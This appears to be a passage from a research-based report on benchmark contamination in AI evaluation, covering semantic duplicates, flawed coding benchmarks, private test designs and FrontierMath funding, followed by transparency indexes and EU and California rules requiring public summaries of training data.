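In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much word matching misses. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates". These are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in other words, pose a more general version of it, or supply the key insight. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a language model judge a selection of the closest matches.

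The search found duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates. The best one caught 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates, and none caught more than 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

Their definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times, and training on such code is closer to reading a textbook than to seeing a leaked exam. These duplicates matter little to a company that wants a model to write common functions, but they matter to anyone who takes the score as evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

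The team also tested whether rewordings raise scores. It fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, with or without 500 reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with the rewordings scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the models trained without them. Deleting every exposed question from a benchmark would therefore not remove the whole advantage. The size of the effect is less certain. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent during training. The team also based the number of rewordings on how often MBPP duplicates occur, and it found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data it searched. The experiment is good evidence that this much exposure can raise scores, but it does not show that published MuSR scores are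 10 points too high.

One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets also contained plain copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since corrected this. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would punish the developer for its openness.

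### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 developers' main models, using results released before September 2024. Nine had enough public information for readers to judge the overlap between training data and test questions. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics or described how they filtered out test questions. The developers of the remaining 21 models had published benchmark scores without adequate information about overlap.

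Even this standard was lenient, because the review did not judge the quality of each developer's method. GPT-4 was one of the nine, although OpenAI had reported no contamination on its Codeforces test. OpenAI's analysis compared runs of characters, so its statement could be accurate about exact copies but miss reworded questions. Outsiders also cannot recompute the figures when the training data is not public.

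Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap figures with their scores, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. They also proposed a shared protocol to make the figures comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to weak incentives.

### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty grading as reasons.

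To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, while another model judged whether they revealed details they had not received. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. The models may have learned the fixes from the Python projects, whose code many AI developers train on, so removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not have been enough to prevent this.

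The grading was a separate problem. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In many cases the tests rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so further gains would increasingly have come from memorized tasks.

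The benchmark is still available. The research group Epoch AI lists it on the page *SWE-bench Verified* with the label "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The top pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3 percent, or 587 tasks. OpenAI's automated review counted 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Other passes may reflect memory of the original fix.

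### Cleaning a benchmark for several models at once

An evaluator who cannot remove test questions from a developer's training data can try to filter the benchmark instead, keeping only the questions that none of the tested models trained on. This requires membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Filtering separately for each model produces different sets of questions, which makes comparison unfair. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, May 2026) presents a method for choosing one set for all the models.

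For each model, the method gives every question a familiarity score, based for example on the probabilities the model assigns to its least expected words. It compares this score with those of *m* calibration texts that are known to be in every model's training data:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration texts that look no more familiar than the question) / (*m* + 1).

If four of 99 calibration texts look no more familiar than the question, *p* is 0.05. A low value suggests that the model did not train on the question. The method takes the highest *p* across all the models, so a question qualifies only if it looks unfamiliar to every model. A standard statistical procedure sets a cutoff that limits the expected share of contaminated questions in the final set. Taking the highest value is very cautious and excludes many clean questions, so Liu and colleagues rescale the values to recover some of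 them.

In a simulation with four models and a limit of 10 percent, the selected set was 3.8 percent contaminated. When separate selections for each model were combined, the set was 76.3 percent contaminated if it kept questions that passed for at least one model, and 36.6 percent if it kept only those that passed for every model. On passages from scientific papers, using 16 versions of the model Pythia-6.9B, the method kept 44.7 percent of the clean items with the rescaling and 9.4 percent without it.

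The guarantee is proved for large samples and assumes that the calibration texts resemble the contaminated questions and that the highest *p* values come mostly from contaminated questions. About 100 calibration texts were enough in the experiments, but Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the models themselves and knew what was in the data. For commercial models, they suggest taking the texts from benchmarks' training splits, sources that developers have named and disclosures required by law. The method therefore needs some reliable disclosure. It also covers only exact copies, so a question that a model saw in paraphrase or translation can count as clean.

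### Fresh questions

Evaluators can write new questions after a model's training ends. LiveBench, for example, adds questions at regular intervals. Once the questions are public, anyone can check them for errors, and developers cannot use them to change the scores of models they have already trained. But developers may train their next models on them, so somebody has to keep paying for new questions, and scores from different editions are hard to compare. Evaluators also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date for its training data.

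Unsolved problems are another source of fresh test questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no answer key to leak. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean version states the original problem correctly. Seventeen of the problems now have solutions. According to Epoch AI, every model it had tested as of 29 October had a published training cutoff earlier than the first of those solutions, but later models may well train on them.

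### Private tests

A benchmark's owner can also keep the questions secret. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, such as its questions, answers and scoring rules, while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The American SAT works roughly this way. The College Board protects its live questions but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, which makes it easy to audit but also lets developers train on it easily.

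Scale AI keeps the questions in its SEAL benchmarks private and publishes only broad information about the tasks. It also supplies training data to developers, so its customers may train on material that resembles the test. Truong and colleagues see this as a conflict of interest. The American standards agency NIST also keeps its test material secret when it evaluates face recognition systems, but it has no commercial stake in the result.

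Test questions are harder to keep secret for AI than for human exams, because testing a closed model usually means sending every question to its developer. Rajore and colleagues describe who must be trusted in each arrangement. If the developer runs the model, the benchmark's owner must trust the developer not to train on the questions. If the model is downloadable, the owner can run it privately, but the public must trust the owner to report the results honestly. If a third party receives both the model and the questions, the developer and the owner must both trust that third party. Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust.

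An auditor can check a private benchmark by inspecting a random sample of its questions. If fewer than 95 percent of all the questions were sound, the chance that 100 picked at random would all be sound is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. To stop the owner from substituting better questions after learning which ones she picked, Rajore and colleagues would have it publish a cryptographic commitment to each question beforehand, so that she can detect any change. The owner could still test models on different questions, unless it also proves that the evaluation used the committed ones.

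### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, became controversial because a company whose models it ranks had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI can block outside audits of a benchmark that ranks its own models.

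Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions when it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

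*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, includes a statement by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the benchmark material. Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, and one that covers only training would still let OpenAI use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

The held-out problems provide a partial check. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it can see, its models should do better on those than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI published this comparison for three models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

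| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and it found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the check is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would need to be about 15 points to stand out clearly from chance. In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. This suggests that those problems are easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen. Comparing how other companies' models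 do on the same two groups would help show whether the unseen problems are easier.

The private questions also contained many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original set. Model rankings stayed similar but all scores rose, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the old scores had understated the models' abilities.

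With errors that common, more than 99 percent of random ten-problem samples would have included at least one faulty problem. An auditor would still have had to recognise the error, and expert mathematicians had already vetted these problems.

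## Rankings of companies by what they disclose

A transparency index ranks companies by how much they disclose, whereas a leaderboard ranks models by performance. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has produced with researchers at other universities since October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or Llama. The latest edition listed on the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) is the third, from December 2025.

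### How a company earns points

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 20 concern training data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages. A separate question covers train-test overlap. The other 79 cover topics such as computing power, safety testing and rules for users, so a company could score 79 while disclosing nothing about its data.

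The definitions are fairly exact. To earn the point for languages, a company must list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of its text, give each one's share to two significant figures and explain how it identified them. For data size, it must count only data used to train the model. For data sources, it needs to list only the five largest of each kind.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to each submit a report answering all 100 of the index's questions about their flagship model. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports for six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two scorers independently marked every answer. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its provisional scores or supply more information. On average,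 companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points.

A company can sometimes earn a point without giving the information. For example, if a cloud provider holds the energy figures, the company can say that it lacks them and name the provider. It can usually also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. In the first edition, a justified refusal was enough for some indicators, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The scorers do not judge conduct, so a company that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still gets the point.

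### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
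| Google | 47 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce the published average.)

Companies earned 31 percent of the available points for data acquisition and 15 percent for data properties. Without IBM, those figures drop to 25 and 8 percent. Eight of the 13 companies earned nothing for data properties, so they did not adequately report even the size of their training data. None earned the point for train-test overlap.

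A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its data. Anthropic ranks fourth, but 43 of its 46 points come from questions about the model and its use. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points available for explaining where its data came from, but none for describing what the data contained. For an author who wants to know whether a company licensed the books it used, the individual answers are more useful than the ranking.

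### How far disclosure really fell

The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline, because both the companies and the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 are revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Wan and colleagues also made several points harder to earn. A company could once earn credit for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

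Most of the drop in the average score came from changes in which companies were included. The nine companies in both editions fell by only six points on average, from 55 to 49. The top scorer of 2024, the group behind the coding model StarCoder, was not in the 2025 edition, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, the average fell by less than two points, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset declines at the other five.

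Some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because they compare answers to the same question.

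### Comparing releases with the same questions

In their October 2026 audit, Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators to every release. All 24 came from the 2025 set and related to pretraining. The audit's 41 entries came from 17 model families. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every decision. The second checker could see the first one's conclusions, so the audit does not measure how often independent scorers would agree.

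The scores ranged from 1 to 18 out of 24, with a median of 6. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. But if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would occur in about a third of all sets of 17 changes. Older models have also had more time to accumulate documentation, which could raise their scores. The audit is therefore weak evidence of a general decline, but good evidence that developers do not steadily disclose more with each release.

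A score can stay the same even when the disclosures behind it change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points on its web crawler, the mix of subjects in its data, and its hardware. It lost points on the amount of computing used, the provider of that computing, and the earlier models it was built on. Olmo 3's documentation is therefore more useful for studying the subject mix but less useful for estimating the cost of training. Across all 24 comparisons, releases gained 28 points and lost 38. A lost point means only that the newer documentation did not meet the requirement. The older documents may still be online, and the practice may not have changed.

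The strict definitions lead to some surprising scores of zero. Only Llama 2 and the first Falcon models met the requirement for language composition. Olmo 3 did not, even though its web data is all in English. No entry met the requirement for train-test overlap, which means publishing figures for every benchmark the developer reports. Llama 3.1's developers had published an overlap analysis, but it covered only some of their benchmarks.

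No entry earned the point for outside access to training data, even though anyone can download Olmo 3's. The definition requires the developer to name an independent organisation with direct access, and releasing the data to everyone evidently did not count. A zero can mean that a developer disclosed nothing, only part of what the question required, or more than it required but in the wrong form.

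### Grading openness instead

The European Open Source AI Index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, assesses how open individual models are. It grades pretraining data and fine-tuning data separately, so a developer can't make a whole model look open by releasing a small fine-tuning set. Within each grade, however, its disclosure standard is looser than Stanford's. Blankvoort explains that a list of sources is enough on its own.

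Meta listed seven data sources for its first Llama model, which would presumably satisfy the European index's standard for pretraining data. Under the Stanford definitions, however, Islam and Zaman gave the model only one of the five points for data properties, the one for size. It is easier to find models with some useful data documentation under the European approach and to see what is missing under the Stanford one. A dataset's licence can be misleading under either approach, and Blankvoort warns against trusting it because many openly licensed datasets contain copyrighted material.

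### Whether the answers are true

A company earns a point in the Stanford index by giving an answer that meets the definition. The scorers do not inspect the training data, so a false answer in the right form would earn the same point as a true one. IBM, for example, reported spending $4 million of its model's $10 million cost on data processing. The figure is useful, but readers have to trust IBM that it is accurate. The AI newsletter Interconnects raised this objection to the first edition, noting that outsiders cannot verify most such claims about closed models.

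The index's rules also permit incomplete answers, because a developer can earn the point by naming only its top five data sources. Books made up 4.5 percent of the first Llama model's training mix, the same share as Wikipedia and code from GitHub, which was just enough to put them in the top five. If their share had been 2 percent, a developer could have left them out and still earned the point. This is a serious gap for authors, because a collection of pirated books can be a small part of a corpus and still contain a great many books.

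It can also be unclear which model an answer describes. IBM's flagship model in the 2025 index was Granite 3.3, but the safety results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are labelled Granite 3.0. IBM may have given newer results elsewhere in the report, or the label may be a mistake. A similar mismatch in an answer about training data would be harder to spot, because readers could not test the data themselves. Companies choose their own flagship in consultation with the researchers. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a company could pick its most transparent model to raise its score.

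EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a harsher critique of the first edition, written by people who had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or who belonged to institutions that had. They argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, and that a company could win by hiring people to write documents. By their count, releasing a model's weights and data earned only three points out of 100. The 2025 edition is similar, with one point each for open weights, outside access to the data and a replicable description of the data.

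The critique also claimed that the scorers missed information in BLOOM-Z's linked papers, which later evidence makes plausible. When the researchers wrote six of the company reports themselves in 2025, their AI agent found relevant material they had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also missed material they had found for an average of eight.

### Whether an index changes what companies disclose

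The best evidence that the index influences companies comes from 2024, when CRFM first asked them to submit reports. Fourteen did, disclosing previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise from 37 to 58.

Three companies were scored on the same model and the same questions in both years, so their scores can be compared more directly. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. AI21 Labs also published its first model card, a standard summary of a model, for the system that was scored. The index evidently prompted some companies to disclose a lot, while others barely responded.

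Most of the new information was about subjects other than training data. The largest group of disclosures concerned data labour, often because a company stated that it had used no outside workers. Scores for access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent, which Bommasani and colleagues attribute to legal risk.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to CRFM. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses too. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined and received no score, while xAI also submitted no report but was scored anyway and finished joint last. The penalty for not submitting a report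 therefore depends partly on whether the researchers score the company.

Customers may have more influence than the ranking. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in 2024 because customers were asking about transparency. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its legal risk, so they have a reason to ask where its data came from. IBM advertises its models to them on this basis. Nearly every answer in IBM's 2025 report followed the format of CRFM's examples, so the index at least gave IBM a template. But the pattern is only suggestive, because there are so few companies and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

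The largest American developers scored near the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. All five are members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation, since it did not submit a report but later discussed its scores with the researchers at length.

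The companies could also have received these scores without caring about their rank. The five companies did worse than the others on questions about data and computing, and slightly better on questions about how people use their models. Large companies have the staff to write usage policies, which their customers need anyway, while lawsuits and competitors give them reasons to keep quiet about data. If those pressures explain the scores, another ranking will do little to change them. Wan and colleagues expect the next improvement in data disclosure to come from European law, which now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

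## Public summaries of training data required by law

Two laws now require developers to publicly describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, including large language models, and California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems. Taking part in Stanford's index is voluntary, but a company that breaks the EU law can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

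The European duty began on 2 August 2025 and applies to open models as well as closed ones. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the European market when it began. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026.

### The EU form, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. The form covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model only looks up while answering a question. A company that modifies another developer's model reports only the data it added and names the original model.

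The first part identifies the developer and the exact model versions, which gives readers a basic check on binding. For each type of data, the developer ticks one of three size ranges, measured after filtering. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion. Many newer models are in the top range. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared 11 models' summaries before enforcement began and found both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, in that range. The developer also describes the kinds of content, the languages and the latest date of collection.

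The second part lists the sources. A developer must name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type used for training. It can describe smaller ones in general terms. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would count as large only above 300 billion tokens. A free collection of two million novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, would total about 260 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name it.

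On the form, developers have to state only whether they have signed licences with rightsholders and which types of data those licences cover. The European Commission justifies this on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. A publisher knows which licences it has signed, but an author may not know that her publisher licensed her book. Developers have to name other private datasets only if those datasets are publicly known.

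For pages it crawled itself, the developer gives the names and purposes of its crawlers, the dates of collection and the kinds of site they visited. It describes how the crawlers behaved, including whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. It must also list the top domains, such as example.com.

Two yes-or-no questions cover user data, one about conversations with the company's AI models and one about data from its other products. Maynard found the answers unusually informative. OpenAI and Meta said they trained on user data, while the developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, said they did not.

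The section on synthetic data covers material that another AI model generated. The developer names that model if it is on the market and otherwise describes it, along with its training data where rightsholders need to know. Without this requirement, a company could train a private model on undisclosed books and then train its public model on the private model's output. A final heading covers everything else, including printed books that the developer scanned.

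The third part deals with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the developer explains how it respected those opt-outs. The form does not require developers to state the proportions of the data mix.

### What the domain list leaves out

The developer must list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The percentage refers to the number of domains, so the share of text the list covers depends on how unevenly the text is spread among them.

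Suppose a company crawls 10 trillion tokens from 10 million domains, and each domain's size is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth-largest has a tenth as much text as the largest. The top *k* of *N* domains then hold a share *H*(*k*) / *H*(*N*) of the text, where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

| | Domains listed | Share of text covered | Domains left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 1,000,000 | 86% | 9,000,000 |
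| Small or medium-sized company | 1,000 | 45% | 9,999,000 |

Real corpora will not follow this pattern exactly, but it roughly shows who would benefit. The large company could leave out any site with fewer than about 600,000 tokens, the length of four or five novels. A national newspaper would almost certainly be on the list, but a novelist with three of her books on her own website would not. The smaller company could omit sites a thousand times larger. A blog hosted on a big platform might also be hard to find, because the form asks only for the main domain.

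Common Crawl creates a larger gap. The list covers only pages that the developer, or someone working for it, crawled. The Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that gets its web text there can name the archive without listing any domains. Most of Olmo 3's data came from Common Crawl, and the form would not require a single website's name for that part. (Readers could find the names anyway, because the Allen Institute released the data.)

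The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list. This would amount to a membership query for whole websites, but developers are not required to answer.

### California's twelve categories

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) counts twelve categories of information that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover. The table lists them beside the closest fields in the EU form.

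| AB 2013 | EU form |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; top domains |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No equivalent |
| Number of data points, which can be a general range | Three size ranges for each type of data |
| Types of data points | Types of content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Optional detail in some descriptions |
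| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes or no for licences from rightsholders |
| Whether there is personal information | Optional detail; questions about user data |
| Whether there is aggregate consumer information | No direct equivalent |
| Cleaning, processing and other changes | Only opt-outs and illegal content |
| Period of collection | Dates of crawling; latest date of collection |
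| Dates when the developer first used the datasets | No equivalent |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes or no, with the names of the models |

California requires developers to say directly whether their training data includes copyrighted material or personal information, but the answers are not very useful. Copyright applies to a text as soon as somebody writes it, so nearly any developer that trains on recent web pages has to answer yes to the copyright question. The EU form is better for following up a suspicion because it asks for names.

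The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. As Shen and colleagues recount, supporters wanted Californians to be able to make informed choices about AI products, while opponents objected that the requirements were vague, hard to meet and a threat to trade secrets. Amendments then required only a high-level summary of the data instead of "a description", and allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

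### What companies published

OpenAI's short California statement lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in nearly the same words in August 2025, in a passage that Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces. The law seems to have added little to this description beyond the mention of synthetic data and some remarks about personal information.

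Google published a single statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail of the three and tried to address every category. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of these statements was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

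Compliance in Europe began slowly. In December 2025, the think tank Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage about training data, even though all three had signed a code of practice that acknowledges the duty to publish a summary.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents to assess in January 2026. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers applied up to 242 checks to each document, weighted them by importance, and combined the results into scores for transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. A file for Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33 and 25 percent. Where the form asks whether the model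 used public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the file as an EU summary and may not have meant it as one.

Bria, an image-generation company, scored 95 percent for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. The reviewers also judged documents without seeing the underlying data, so they could not tell whether the answers were true. Still, the results undermine the argument that the form is too burdensome. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, point out that if small teams can complete it, well-funded companies can too.

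Most large developers had published something by the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the Dublin group behind the January assessment, gave the summaries an average of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, the information most valuable to publishers. Most developers said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so readers cannot look up the pages it contained. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

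The AI Accountability Lab keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, it had found 80 summaries, graded 64 of them and identified 46 models that seemed to need a summary but lacked one. The table shows one graded model from each of several developers.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Example of a model with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
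| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ | – |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ | – |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ | – |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ | Nova 2 Sonic |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | Devstral 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | Claude Opus 4.6 |
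| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | – |
| IBM | – | – | – | Granite 4.2 |
| Writer | – | – | – | Palmyra X6 |

The rise from 39 summaries to 80 overstates the growth in participation, because 12 of the 16 ungraded documents are Microsoft's, many of them for older models. But some companies did start publishing summaries. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

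IBM and Writer took the top two places in Stanford's 2025 index, but the lab could not find an EU summary from either. The summaries may exist, since the lab had trouble finding several others, and its view of which models need one is preliminary. Even so, a company can evidently do well in a voluntary ranking without publishing the legally required summary where researchers can find it. Only four developers, all European, received an A or A+ for transparency: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha.

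### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

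According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the letters went to more than 30 developers. One set concerned safety. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed particularly at companies that had not published summaries or joined voluntary talks with the Office. Recipients must supply documents and answers by a deadline, and the Office can fine them for misleading replies.

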